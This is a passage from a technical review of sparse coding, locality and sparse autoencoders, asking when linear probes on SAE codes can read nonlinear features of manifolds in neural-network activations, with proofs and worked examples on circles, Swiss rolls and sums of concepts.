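The third test used Caltech-101, which has 9,144 photographs in 101 classes plus a background class. A whole photograph varies too much to code as one vector, so Yu and Zhang coded small patches, each summarised by the directions of its edges. They pooled the codes over 21 regions of the photograph and trained a linear classifier on 30 images per class. When they pooled by taking the maximum of each code entry within a region, sparse coding reached 73.20% accuracy and local coding 73.14% over ten random splits, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Taking the average instead lowered accuracy by more than six points, to 66.68% and 66.72%. The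 distance penalty made almost no difference under either pooling rule.

The sparse codes were again local, which Yu and Zhang give as the reason the two methods tied. Their distance measurements support this explanation, but the methods would also tie if locality did not matter for the task. Only the Swiss roll experiment, which uses artificial data, compares a local code with a clearly non-local one. Yu and Zhang conclude that sparse coding often gives nearly local codes on real data, but leave open when this happens.

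### Codes that are local by design

The simplest way to guarantee locality is to choose the nearby atoms before computing their weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2010) did this in locality-constrained linear coding, a method for classifying images. Its fast version finds the K atoms nearest to the data point, then solves a small constrained least-squares problem for their weights. All other atoms get zero weight. The full version uses a distance penalty and has a closed-form solution, so it avoids the iterative search that sparse coding needs. Some newer autoencoders also build distance into the encoder.

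"Nearest" here means nearest in the surrounding space. Where two turns of a Swiss roll almost touch, some of the nearest atoms may belong to the wrong turn, and a property that depends on position along the sheet can have a very different value on that turn. Sparsity can help here. *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) cites earlier work in which choosing atoms by sparse approximation separated nearby manifolds better than choosing the nearest neighbours.

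A distance penalty can also guarantee locality without a separate search. As described above, Mueller and colleagues showed that if the weights are non-negative and sum to one, a small enough penalty selects the corners of the Delaunay simplex around the data point. When the reconstruction is exact, the proof is short. Let c be any fixed point. Because the weights sum to one and rebuild x,

Σ wᵢ‖aᵢ − x‖² = Σ wᵢ‖aᵢ − c‖² − ‖x − c‖².

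Let c and R be the centre and radius of the sphere through the corners of the simplex that contains x. By the definition of a Delaunay triangulation, no atom lies inside this sphere, so every distance ‖aᵢ − c‖ is at least R. The penalty is therefore at least R² − ‖x − c‖². A code reaches this lower bound only if all its weight is on atoms at distance exactly R from c. If no other atom lies on the sphere, these atoms are the corners of the simplex.

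Under the same constraints, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so their absolute values also sum to one. The ordinary sparsity penalty is therefore the same for every allowed code, and anything that makes the code local must come from the distances.

The result is weaker for high-dimensional data because d, in the bound of d + 1 nonzero weights, is the dimension of the surrounding space rather than of the manifold. For an activation with 4,000 dimensions, the bound allows 4,001 nonzero weights. The result also requires the atoms to surround the data point. If they do not, the reconstruction approaches the closest point in the region they enclose as the penalty shrinks, and some error remains.

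### Locality from similarity

A code can become local without any distance penalty or dictionary of locations. Nonnegative similarity matching, a method from theoretical neuroscience, gives each input x_t a vector y_t of unit responses. The responses cannot be negative, and the length of each vector is at most 1. One version of the method, which Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2019), in *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms*, use to explain the idea, minimises the sum over all pairs of inputs of

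(τ − x_t·x_s)(y_t·y_s),

where τ is a fixed threshold. If two inputs have a similarity x_t·x_s above τ, the sum falls when their responses overlap. If their similarity is below τ, the best value of y_t·y_s is zero. Since no response can be negative, this means that no unit may respond to both inputs. Each unit therefore tends to respond only to inputs that resemble each other.

If the data form well-separated clusters, the solution gives each cluster its own unit. If they form a continuous manifold, the units tile it with overlapping response regions. Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018) proved in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks* that such local responses are optimal on symmetric manifolds. On a circle, in the limit of infinitely many units, each unit's response is the top of a cosine wave, with the rest cut off at zero.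 Pehlevan and Chklovskii report similar solutions for the sphere and the set of all three-dimensional rotations. Units with these responses resemble place cells in the hippocampus of rats and mice, which respond when the animal is in one small area. Bhalla and colleagues take this kind of population coding as a reason to expect tiling in artificial networks too.

The proof depends on the symmetry of these manifolds, so for other data the evidence comes from simulations. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) trained a network of 100 units on 71 photographs of a shoe, which turned by 5 degrees between photographs. Each unit learned to respond to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the rotation.

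Tiling also made labels linearly readable. Genkin, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2019), in *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds*, trained 40 units on two interlocking arcs that no straight line can separate. No unit responded on both arcs, and a single linear unit with a clipped output learned to tell the arcs apart from one labelled point on each. They also coloured a Swiss roll with chessboard patterns of various sizes. A linear classifier can predict a point's colour from the responses of 200 tiling units, but not from the raw coordinates. The finest chessboards were the hardest, as one would expect if accuracy depends on how much the label varies within one unit's region.

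The linearization lemma does not directly cover these codes, because the method does not reconstruct the input from its units. The codes still support the broader idea that local responses let a linear probe treat different parts of a manifold separately.

Whether the units tile also depends on the data. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (Sridharan, Bahroun and Sengupta, 2026) uses a related objective that fixes each input's total similarity to all the others. This makes the result independent of the origin, as the sum-to-one rule does in local coordinate coding. With points from a ring as input, 100 units tiled the ring. The same algorithm learned edge detectors from small patches of colour photographs, at the sparsest setting tested. An edge detector responds to one part of a patch regardless of the rest, so its response does not show where the whole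 patch lies in the space of patches.

### Several points on one manifold

The sparse manifold transform is a way to keep the idea of locality when the data consist of parts. Chen and colleagues observe that even a 16 by 16 pixel patch can contain several edges moving in different directions, so it makes little sense to treat the patch as one point on a manifold of fixed dimension.

They apply the idea of a manifold to the atoms instead. Sparse coding of natural images learns atoms that look like short edges. Four numbers describe each edge: two for position, one for orientation and one for size. The atoms can therefore serve as landmarks on a four-dimensional manifold of possible edges. A patch with three edges corresponds to three points on this manifold. An edge in the image rarely matches an atom exactly, so the code represents it by a small cluster of neighbouring atoms, much as the two-neighbour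 code represents a point on the circle. In one of their illustrations, eight nonzero weights represent three edges. The active atoms are close to the individual edges but may be far from the whole patch, so the locality term in the lemma can still be large.

The transform first uses ordinary sparse coding to turn the patch into a code z, then uses a matrix P to map z to a shorter vector Pz. Chen and colleagues choose P so that each video frame's vector is close to the average of the vectors for the frames before and after it. A normalisation condition rules out the trivial solution P = 0. Each row of P is in effect a linear probe on the sparse code, trained without labels so that its output varies smoothly over time.

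Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on a disc with 300 landmarks, coding each moving point by the landmarks nearest to it. The method learned 21 rows, which form smooth waves of increasing frequency across the disc. Two of these rows are simple slopes, which are enough to locate a single point. If four points are present at once, each slope gives only a sum over all four. Using all 21 rows, they could recover the four points, apart from small shifts in position.

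Much of this framework is assumed rather than derived. Chen and colleagues state three assumptions:

- The learned atoms sample a smooth, low-dimensional manifold.
- The sparse code approximates a few points on that manifold, and some linear map preserves their arrangement.
- Continuous change in the input moves these points along straight paths after the map.

The sparse coding objective doesn't guarantee any of them. In the demonstration on the disc, the code was local because of the nearest-neighbour rule, although Chen and colleagues say that the choice of sparse solver makes no difference there.

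The evidence from real data is indirect but fairly good. For patches of natural video, a code with 4,000 atoms changed erratically from frame to frame, while a linear map of the code to 200 dimensions changed smoothly. Chen and colleagues argue that no linear map could do this if the code responded to smooth motion at random. Atoms that were neighbours after the map were also more alike in length and orientation than atoms that were neighbours in pixel space. But this evidence concerns edges in images, which have an obvious arrangement by position and angle. Atoms learned from other data may have no such arrangement, so someone would have to test for one.

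### How much depends on the dictionary?

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested how much the success of linear classifiers on sparse codes depends on the learned atoms. They combined several ways of obtaining a dictionary with several ways of computing a code from it, and compared the results on three sets of images. Dictionaries from fast vector quantization did as well as those from sparse coding, and so did dictionaries of randomly chosen training examples. The choice of encoder mattered more, and a simple one, such as a soft threshold, was often enough. A soft threshold subtracts a constant from each response and sets negative results to zero. Some of the combinations gave the best results then known on two of the image sets.

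A later version of the sparse manifold transform gives similar evidence. In *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022) used random image patches as atoms for CIFAR-10 and set each code entry to 1 if the similarity to its atom passed a threshold, and to 0 otherwise. With 65,536 atoms, a nearest-neighbour classifier on the resulting representation reached 81.1% accuracy without colour augmentation. Accuracy dropped considerably when they replaced the linear map of the second step with one that didn't depend on which patches were neighbours.

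The benefit might therefore come from the nonlinear encoding alone, with no need for locality. The circle shows that this is possible. Take twelve evenly spaced ReLU units with responses max(0, cos(θ − θⱼ) − ½), so that each is active over 120 degrees. A linear probe on these responses reads sin 3θ with an R² of about 0.99. Now change −½ to +½. Each unit is then active over 240 degrees, and about eight of the twelve respond to any given point. This code is neither local nor very sparse, yet the R² is exactly the same. The reason is that

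max(0, cos θ + ½) = cos θ + ½ + max(0, −cos θ − ½),

so each wide unit equals a linear function of the point plus a narrow unit on the opposite side of the circle. In the probe for sin 3θ, the linear parts cancel out.

If the reconstruction is accurate, locality is thus sufficient for reading smooth functions, but it is not necessary. A high linear probe score does not show that a code is local or that training found meaningful atoms, so random dictionaries are a useful baseline, including for SAEs.

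The theorem still holds, because it does not depend on where the atoms come from. Random training examples are good anchor points, since they lie on or near the data manifold and a thresholded encoder responds only to those that resemble the input. The results of Coates and Ng may therefore depend on locality, even though nobody trained the atoms to be local. In the Swiss roll experiment, the local encoder succeeded and the sparse one failed with the same 128 random atoms, which also fits their conclusion that the encoder matters most.

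## Which of the theorem's conditions does a sparse autoencoder meet?

A linear probe can read sin 3θ on a circle from twelve evenly spaced, untrained ReLU units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same kind of encoder, plus atoms fitted to the data, but its training directly targets only one of the linearization lemma's conditions, accurate reconstruction. The lemma also assumes that the weights sum to one, and its bound is small if the reconstruction is accurate, the anchors lie near the data and most of the weight falls on nearby anchors.

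### The sum of the weights

The weights in an SAE's code can add up to any non-negative number. Call the sum s and the reconstruction x′, and write γ_v for the weight on anchor v. In the proof of the lemma, the gradient terms dropped out because Σ γ_v (v − x′) was zero. That sum now equals (1 − s)x′, and the same steps give

f(x′) − Σ γ_v f(v) = (1 − s)[f(x′) − ∇f(x′)·x′] − Σ γ_v [f(v) − f(x′) − ∇f(x′)·(v − x′)].

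The last sum is the part that the locality term already bounds. The extra error is therefore at most

|1 − s| · |f(x′) − ∇f(x′)·x′|.

The second factor is the absolute value at the origin of the tangent to f at x′. It is zero if f(x) = w·x. If f also contains a constant, the factor equals the absolute value of that constant, which the probe's own constant can absorb. If f is curved, the extra error remains. With the gentler formula for sin 3θ, the second factor is 2|sin 3θ| on the unit circle, so weights that sum to 0.9 can add an error of up to 0.2.

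The lemma holds again if we add an anchor at the origin with weight 1 − s. The weights then sum to one, and the reconstruction stays the same because the new anchor is the zero vector. The probe gains the term (1 − s)f(0), which is a constant plus a linear function of the old code, so an ordinary probe with a constant already includes it. However, the locality term grows by β|1 − s|‖x′‖^(1+p). In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use a similar method to show that codes that must sum to one can still express ordinary sparse coding with non-negative weights. They shrink the data until no code sums to more than one, then give the remaining weight to an all-zero atom.

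If the SAE adds a constant vector b₀ to its reconstruction, the anchors are b₀ + aⱼ, and the extra anchor is b₀. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) follows the common training recipe in which b₀ starts at the geometric median of the data, so the extra anchor starts in the middle of the data. Yu and Zhang had already noted that the sum matters less when all the data lie close to a well-chosen origin. The extra term is consistent with this, since it shrinks as the reconstruction gets closer to b₀.

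### Directions in place of locations

An anchor point is a location near the data, whereas an SAE's atom is a direction, represented by a vector of length 1. Bhalla and colleagues make the same distinction between two families of dictionaries. Ordinary SAEs belong to the first, in which the atoms are unit vectors and the weights can be any non-negative numbers. In the second, the atoms can be points anywhere in the space, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. If the activations have a length of about 50, a unit atom is far from all of them.

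Rescaling an atom, though, doesn't change what a linear probe can compute. A weight of zⱼ on aⱼ contributes the same as a weight of zⱼ/rⱼ on rⱼaⱼ, and the probe can absorb the factor rⱼ. The lemma's bound therefore holds for every choice of lengths, and we can choose the lengths that minimize it. If the data lie on a circle of radius 50 around b₀, choosing rⱼ = 50 puts every atom that points at the circle on it. This choice also brings the sum of the weights close to one if each point's active atoms are close to that point and the reconstruction is good.

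Rescaling works if each atom's ray, starting at b₀, passes close to the manifold at a single distance. It fails for a straight segment that points away from b₀, because the whole segment lies on one ray and no single length puts the atom close to all of it. It can also fail when atoms do not point at the manifold. Suppose the circle lies far from b₀, and the SAE uses one atom for the circle's centre and other atoms for the displacement from the centre. No rescaling then brings the displacement atoms close to the data. If the centre atom always has the same weight, adding its contribution to b₀ moves the origin to the circle's centre. If its weight varies from point to point, this repair is only approximate.

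How researchers scale the activations before training also matters. Bhalla and colleagues divide every activation by the average length, so individual lengths still differ. Nelson and colleagues' recipe scales every input to length 1. When b₀ is small, this puts the data and the atoms on the same sphere, which makes the atoms plausible anchors as they stand. But it also erases any information the model stored in the length.

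### What 85% of the variance leaves out

Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs of five types on activations from layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They set a minimum of 85% variance explained for their main experiments. One SAE reached 96%, and the other 24 fell between 84% and 89%. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance leaves 15% unexplained, so the root-mean-square length of the residual is √0.15 ≈ 0.39 times that of the centred activations. Reducing this ratio to 0.1 would require explaining 99% of the variance.

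Nelson and colleagues report similar errors for TopK SAEs. On inputs of length 1, the mean squared error was 0.166 for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 0.217 for DINOv2, an image model, so the root-mean-square residuals were 0.41 and 0.47.

On a circle of radius 1, a residual of 0.39 makes the first term of the lemma's bound for sin 3θ 3 × 0.39, or about 1.16. This is above 1, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee at this level of reconstruction.

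The probe may still do well, because the lemma covers the worst case for the direction of the residual. An SAE whose only fault is to shrink every centred activation to 61% of its length, as a strong sparsity penalty might, explains 85% of the variance. Its code has lost no information, since a probe can use larger weights to compensate. If instead the data lie on an ellipse with 15% of the variance along its short axis, and the code depends only on the position along the long axis, the SAE also explains 85% of the variance, but the best probe for the position along the short axis has an R² of 0. Variance explained cannot distinguish the two cases. It is also an average over all activations, so a good figure can hide a poor fit on one manifold.

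Some of the residual comes from having too few active atoms. Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space and trained several SAEs on them. A TopK SAE explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs could activate more units for higher-dimensional clusters, so they did not need a separate setting for each. These results fit the manifold theorem, whose construction uses up to m + 1 anchors per point on a manifold of intrinsic dimension m.

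The one-step encoder can also cause reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues tested this on artificial data that 4,096 random atoms could reconstruct exactly. Replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step encoder lowered the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same change lowered it only from 0.179 to 0.148, so a better encoder alone does not remove most of the error there.

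### Locality without a reward for it

The SAE loss has no term for the distance between atoms and data. Bhalla and colleagues note that it rewards reconstruction but not any coherent treatment of the geometric objects behind the data. The sparsity penalty can still favour nearby atoms indirectly, because SAE weights are non-negative and the atoms all have the same length. On the unit circle, for example, four atoms along the axes reconstruct every point exactly with an average total weight of 1.27. With twelve evenly spaced atoms, each point can be reconstructed exactly from its two nearest atoms, and the average falls to 1.02. The penalty on total weight therefore favours the larger dictionary and the local code.

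The same reasoning extends to higher dimensions. Suppose the atoms have unit length and surround the origin, and the code is the non-negative one that rebuilds x exactly with the smallest total weight. The ray through x leaves the atoms' convex hull, the smallest convex body that contains them all, through one of its faces, and the code uses the atoms at that face's corners. No atom lies beyond the plane of the face, so the plane cuts off a cap of the sphere with no atoms inside it. The direction of x lies in this empty cap, and the atoms in use lie on its rim. This is the Delaunay rule on a sphere. The code is local if the empty caps are small, as they are when the atoms densely cover a circle. If the atoms lie on a curve that winds through many dimensions, an empty cap can be wide even when the atoms are close together along the curve, and its rim can pass through distant atoms.

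A trained SAE also need not find the cheapest code, since its encoder takes a single step. For TopK, that step has a geometric meaning of its own. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, prove that TopK keeps the k units whose centres are closest to x under a shifted squared distance. If wⱼ is the row of W for unit j, expanding the square gives

‖x − wⱼ‖² − (2bⱼ + ‖wⱼ‖²) = ‖x‖² − 2(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

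The k largest values of wⱼ·x + bⱼ are therefore the k smallest values on the left. If all rows have the same length and all biases are equal, TopK selects exactly the k nearest rows, much as locality-constrained linear coding selects the nearest atoms. In general, the biases and row lengths also affect the selection, so TopK can select a unit with a large bias even when its row is far from x. These distances are also measured to the encoder's rows, while the lemma's anchors come from the decoder, and training can leave the two pointing in different directions.

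A code that selects the nearest units can still be a poor one. Suppose twelve units are spaced evenly around the unit circle, with W = Aᵀ and no biases. If k units are active at a time, each unit responds on an arc of k × 30 degrees. The best linear probe for sin 3θ has an R² of 0.84 for k = 2, 0.99 for k = 4 and 0 for k = 6. With six active units, each unit responds on exactly half the circle, where the symmetry argument shows that the probe must fail. With two, the code is very local, but each unit's response stays above 0.86 throughout its arc and then drops abruptly to zero. The probe's output is therefore nearly a square wave, which is only a rough approximation of sin 3θ.

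### What a linear probe on the code can compute

With ReLU units, a linear probe on the code computes

F(x) = c + Σ uⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

F is a neural network with one hidden layer. Training on reconstruction has already set the first layer, and the labels determine only c and the numbers uⱼ. F is piecewise linear in the activation. While the same units are active, its slope is Σ uⱼwⱼ, summed over those units. The slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, on the flat surfaces wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0.

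As before, these functions include every linear function of the reconstruction. They sometimes also include linear functions of the activation itself, even when the reconstruction is poor. For example, if two units have opposite encoder rows and no biases, the difference between their responses is exactly wⱼ·x. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found many pairs of nearly opposite atoms in trained dictionaries, so approximate versions of this case may be common.

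The probe cannot choose a separate slope for each linear region, because it has only m + 1 numbers to fit, where m is the number of SAE units. Budd and colleagues note that the SAE can divide the space into as many as 2^m regions with ReLU, and into one region for every choice of k units with TopK. If f bends sharply where no unit switches, no choice of uⱼ will reproduce the bend. A network trained on the labels could move its switching surfaces to where f bends, but the probe has to use the ones the SAE learned for reconstruction.

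Budd and colleagues also work out the most accurate autoencoder that is linear within each region. It divides the data into clusters and runs a separate principal component analysis in each one. On 100 points from three clusters in the plane, a TopK SAE was more accurate than cluster centres alone but less accurate than cluster centres with one local component each. When each cluster has its own analysis, the same code entry has unrelated meanings in different clusters, so a single linear probe could not use it properly. One could give every cluster its own entries, as local coordinate coding with tangents does, but this would make the code much longer. An SAE shares its atoms between regions, which lowers its accuracy but lets one probe weight apply in every region.

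### Where a single unit responds

Hindupur and colleagues classify encoders by the region of activation space in which one unit is active.

| Encoder | Region where a unit responds | Response at the edge of the region |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Everything on one side of a flat surface (a half-space) | Rises continuously from zero |
| JumpReLU | A half-space | Jumps from zero to the threshold |
| TopK without encoder biases | A union of unbounded pyramids with their tips at the origin | Usually jumps from zero |

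If the encoder subtracts a constant vector from the activation first, the tips of the pyramids lie at that vector instead of the origin.

A half-space extends to infinity, so only its intersection with the manifold can be local. On a circle of radius 1, a unit with a direction of length 1 and threshold t responds to points whose angle to that direction is less than arccos t. These points form an arc with a half-width of 90 degrees for t = 0, 26 degrees for t = 0.9 and 8 degrees for t = 0.99. Twelve ReLU units with a threshold of 0.9 let a linear probe read sin 3θ with an R² of about 0.98. On a sphere, the arc becomes a round cap with the same angular radius.

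A flat surface can only divide a straight segment in two, so it cannot isolate a short stretch in the middle. Let q be the position along the segment, from 0 to 1. A unit with response max(0, q − t) is active from t to the end of the segment, and a unit pointing the other way is active from the start to its threshold. A code made of such units is not local, because a point near q = 1 activates nearly every unit of the first kind.

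A linear probe on this code can nevertheless produce every continuous, piecewise linear function whose bends lie at the thresholds. If there is a unit with its threshold at the start of the segment, that unit's weight sets the initial slope, and each later weight sets the change of slope at its own threshold. With thresholds a distance h apart, the probe can match f at every threshold and at both ends, with an error of at most h²/8 times the largest second derivative of f. That is the same order of accuracy as a local code gives. In fact a fixed linear map turns one code into the other. The triangular response of a local code around the point t equals

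[max(0, q − t + h) − 2 max(0, q − t) + max(0, q − t − h)] / h.

As with the wide units on the circle, the probe does not need a local code.

However, an SAE is unlikely to learn the extra units, because one unit with its threshold at the start of the segment already reconstructs all of it, and more units would make the code less sparse without improving the reconstruction. With only that one unit, a probe can read only linear functions of q. On a circle, extra atoms lower the sparsity penalty, so training is more likely to add them. The nonlinear functions of a feature that a probe can read from an SAE's code may therefore depend on the feature's shape in the model, and a straight line is the least favourable shape.

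Curved manifolds can also have patches that no ReLU unit can isolate. A unit can respond on one small patch and nowhere else only if a hyperplane separates that patch from the rest of the manifold. No hyperplane does this for a patch on the inner turns of a Swiss roll, because every half-space that contains a point there also contains part of an outer turn.

Hindupur and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem with six clusters in the plane, 60 degrees apart, at alternating distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, whose sides are 1.5 from the origin, so any half-plane that contains the centre of an inner cluster also contains the centre of an outer one. The researchers scored each unit by F1, which is 1 if the unit responds to every point of one cluster and to nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored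 1 on an outer cluster and no more than 0.5 on an inner one. The regions where TopK units respond were more flexible but still fitted the inner cluster poorly. Hindupur and colleagues also designed a distance-based encoder for such cases, which scored 1 on both.

A low F1 score for every unit doesn't rule out a good linear probe, because a probe can combine units. Along the direction of an inner cluster, that cluster's centre is at position 1, its two outer neighbours are at 1.5, and the other three are at −0.5 or below. If the SAE has learned a few ReLU units with this direction and suitably different thresholds, a probe can combine them into a bump around position 1 and pick out most of the inner cluster.

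### Features stored as magnitude

A TopK encoder without biases cannot supply such thresholds. Multiplying the activation x by a positive number multiplies every entry of Wx by the same number, so the encoder selects the same k units and the code scales with the input. Along any ray from the origin, a linear probe on the code therefore outputs a constant plus a multiple of the distance r. The encoder that Nelson and colleagues use subtracts b₀ first, so the same holds along rays from b₀.

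Suppose that r is uniform between 0 and 1 along one ray, and a property is present when r exceeds ½. The best linear probe explains 75% of the variance of this label, no matter how many atoms the SAE has, but comparing the probe's output with a cutoff still classifies every case correctly. If the property is present only when r lies between ¼ and ¾, the probe has an R² of exactly 0. A cutoff doesn't solve this either, because it divides the ray only once and a band needs two cuts. Any smooth bump that is symmetric about r = ½ also has an R² of 0, so the jumps at the band's edges are not the cause of the failure.

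ReLU units with biases can have different thresholds along the same ray, so a probe on them can detect whether a point's distance along the ray falls within a band. But because the ray is straight, an SAE can reconstruct it with only one unit. If every input is scaled to length 1 before training and b₀ is zero, the code contains no information about that distance.

Some networks store information this way. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols, one at a time, and then repeat them. The network has to hold the whole sequence in one vector. In the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, each symbol had roughly the same direction at every position, and the position determined its magnitude. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion"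 representation, because the network reads out the largest component, subtracts it and repeats this for the next. With 30 possible symbols, the network needs to distinguish only 30 directions, instead of about 300 if each symbol had a different direction at each position.

Csordás and colleagues found the evidence by editing the stored vector. To replace one symbol with another, they added the difference between the two symbols' learned vectors, scaled by a factor that depended on the position. In the 64-dimensional networks, 87% of these edits produced the intended sequence. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, worked at most 1% of the time. In the 1,024-dimensional networks, the subspace edits always worked, so the larger networks had linear representations available.

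A given symbol is stored at a middle position if its magnitude lies within a band, and a linear probe cannot detect this from a code that merely scales with its input. The difficulty goes beyond TopK. On the 64-dimensional networks, a multilayer probe that predicted the whole sequence at once failed, as did the linear probe, while probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. Even an SAE with well-placed thresholds might therefore not make the sequence linearly readable.

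It is unclear whether large language models do anything similar. Csordás and colleagues saw reasons to expect it in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but did not test any. Transformers typically rescale each activation before passing it to a layer, so its overall length is a poor place to store information. But rescaling preserves the relative magnitude of one component, so a model could still use that.

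## What happens when an activation is a sum of many concepts?

The circles and sheets so far came one at a time. In a language model, the activation for the word "Tuesday" in a news report may carry the weekday, the year, the tone of the text and its language all at once. Bhalla and colleagues call such features concepts and describe their combination as an additive mixture of manifolds. Each concept has its own manifold Mᵢ, and the activation is a sum of one point from each manifold whose concept is present:

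x = Σ mᵢ, with mᵢ in Mᵢ and i running over a small set S of concepts.

If every manifold is a ray from the origin, each term in the sum is a strength times a fixed direction, which is the usual picture of superposition. If the flat subspaces containing the manifolds have more dimensions in total than the activation does, they overlap and the concepts interfere. Bhalla and colleagues use this model as a case where they can prove results, and do not claim that real networks follow it exactly. They point out that earlier methods for manifolds, including local coordinate coding, assume that each data point belongs to only one manifold.

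### No atom is close to the whole activation

Suppose an activation is the sum of four perpendicular parts of length 1, and the dictionary contains an atom equal to each part. A weight of 1 on each atom reconstructs the activation exactly. But each atom is at distance √3 from the activation, because their difference is the sum of the other three parts. With p = 1, the locality sum in the linearization lemma is therefore 4 × 3 = 12. For one circle with 24 anchors, the same sum is at most about 0.017.

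The weights also sum to 4, so the lemma needs an extra anchor at the origin with weight −3, which adds another 12. If the four parts lie on four circles and the target is sin 3θ on the first, the bound is 72, even though the target stays between −1 and 1. Longer atoms with smaller weights reduce the locality sum, but never below about 10.6.

Atoms placed at whole sums would be close to the activation, but the dictionary would need one for every combination of positions. Four circles with 24 positions each have 24⁴ = 331,776 combinations. This is the exponential growth in the manifold theorem, since the joint manifold has an intrinsic dimension of four. The dictionary would also need a separate set of atoms for every group of concepts that can occur together. If any four of 1,000 circular concepts may be present, that makes more than 10¹⁶ atoms, compared with 24,000 for covering each circle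 separately.

### Sums of functions of single concepts

The lemma still works if we apply it to each part instead of to the whole. Suppose the dictionary has a separate group of atoms for each manifold, and the code on group i depends only on mᵢ. Suppose also that the weights in a group sum to one when its concept is present and are all zero when it is absent. Take a target of the form

f(x) = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ),

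where fᵢ counts as zero if concept i is absent. A probe that gives each atom v in group i the weight fᵢ(v) has an error of at most

Σ [αᵢ‖mᵢ − γ(mᵢ)‖ + βᵢ Σ |γ_v| ‖v − γ(mᵢ)‖^(1+p)],

with the outer sum over the concepts that are present. The errors add, and absent concepts contribute nothing. For the sum of four waves sin 3θᵢ, with 24 anchors on each circle, the error at midpoints is at most 4 × 0.070 = 0.28. If the angles are independent, the typical error only doubles, because the four errors partly cancel. To read a function of one concept, the probe can put zero weight on all the other groups, and the bound is then the same as for a single circle.

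All of this depends on the encoder keeping the concepts apart. That is easy when their subspaces are perpendicular, because a unit whose encoder row lies in the plane of the first circle does not respond to the other concepts. When the subspaces overlap, the other concepts shift the unit's input. This affects narrow units most, so a finer tiling needs a cleaner separation of the concepts. For example, a unit that responds only within 15 degrees of its centre has a threshold of cos 15°, or 0.966, so its input exceeds the threshold by at most 0.034. Interference of −0.04 stops the unit from responding at all, while interference of +0.1 doubles the half-width of its arc to 30 degrees.

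TopK adds a further difficulty, because all the concepts share the same k places. For example, suppose two perpendicular circles have radii 1 and 0.4, each with twelve evenly spaced units and no biases, and k is 4. The four largest responses on the big circle are always at least 0.5, and no response on the small circle exceeds 0.4, so all four places go to the big circle. The code then contains no information about the position on the small circle, even though the two circles do not interfere. Training could counter this with biases or a different choice of atoms, but the TopK rule itself does not reserve places for weaker concepts.

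### Functions of two concepts together

A linear probe on separate groups can only produce a sum of functions of single concepts. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be independent, uniform angles on two circles, and let the target be sin θ₁ sin θ₂. Since sin θ₂ averages to zero for every value of θ₁, the target is uncorrelated with any function of θ₁, and by symmetry with any function of θ₂. The best additive approximation therefore explains none of the variance, however finely the atoms cover each circle. Tiling the pair jointly solves the problem but takes 24 × 24 = 576 atoms instead of 48. Doing this for every pair among 1,000 circles would take about 288 million atoms.

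How much a probe loses depends on the function and on how often the concepts occur. Any function of two independent concepts is the sum of a constant, one part for each concept alone, and an interaction that is uncorrelated with every function of a single concept. The probe can read everything except the interaction. For two independent yes-or-no concepts that are each present half the time, the single-concept parts explain two thirds of the variance of "both are present" (AND) and none of the variance of "exactly one is present" (XOR). If each concept is present in only 1% of inputs, they explain 2% of the variance of AND and 98% of the variance of XOR. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so their XOR is almost the same as their sum.

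A linear probe can read the product sin θ₁ sin θ₂ better from a code that mixes the concepts than from one that separates them. Let s₁ = sin θ₁ and s₂ = sin θ₂, and take four ReLU units with inputs s₁ + s₂, −s₁ − s₂, s₁ − s₂ and s₂ − s₁. The responses of the first two units add up to |s₁ + s₂|, and those of the other two add up to |s₁ − s₂|. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives twice the smaller of |s₁| and |s₂|, with the sign of s₁s₂. A linear probe on just these four units reads sin θ₁ sin θ₂ with an R² of 0.98.

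An SAE is unlikely to learn units for combinations of two concepts if the concepts usually occur apart, because atoms that each follow a single concept then give a sparser code. Separating the concepts makes the code easier to interpret, but it also prevents a linear probe from reading their interactions unless the model has already computed them.

### Why joint landmarks do not separate the concepts

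Bhalla and colleagues show a problem with applying the sum-to-one rule to a sum of concepts when the dictionary consists of points, which they call landmarks. Let M₁ and M₂ lie in perpendicular subspaces, and suppose every point of M₂ is at least δ from the origin. If each landmark lies within ε of the joint manifold, the set of all sums m₁ + m₂, then every landmark is at least δ − ε from M₁.

To prove this, we write a landmark as P = m₁ + m₂ + r, where r has length at most ε. For any point m₁′ of M₁, projecting P − m₁′ onto the subspace of M₂ removes m₁ and m₁′ and leaves m₂ plus the projection of r. This remaining vector has length at least δ − ε. Projection can't lengthen a vector, so the distance from P to m₁′ is also at least δ − ε. With two circles of radius 1, landmarks exactly on the joint manifold are at least 1 away from each circle, no matter how many landmarks there are.

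No subset of the landmarks can recover the shape of one concept, because every landmark stands for a particular combination of both concepts. Bhalla and colleagues add that the midpoint of two landmarks generally corresponds to no point on either manifold. That argument is weaker, since the midpoint of two neighbouring landmarks on a single circle is also off the circle, though only slightly.

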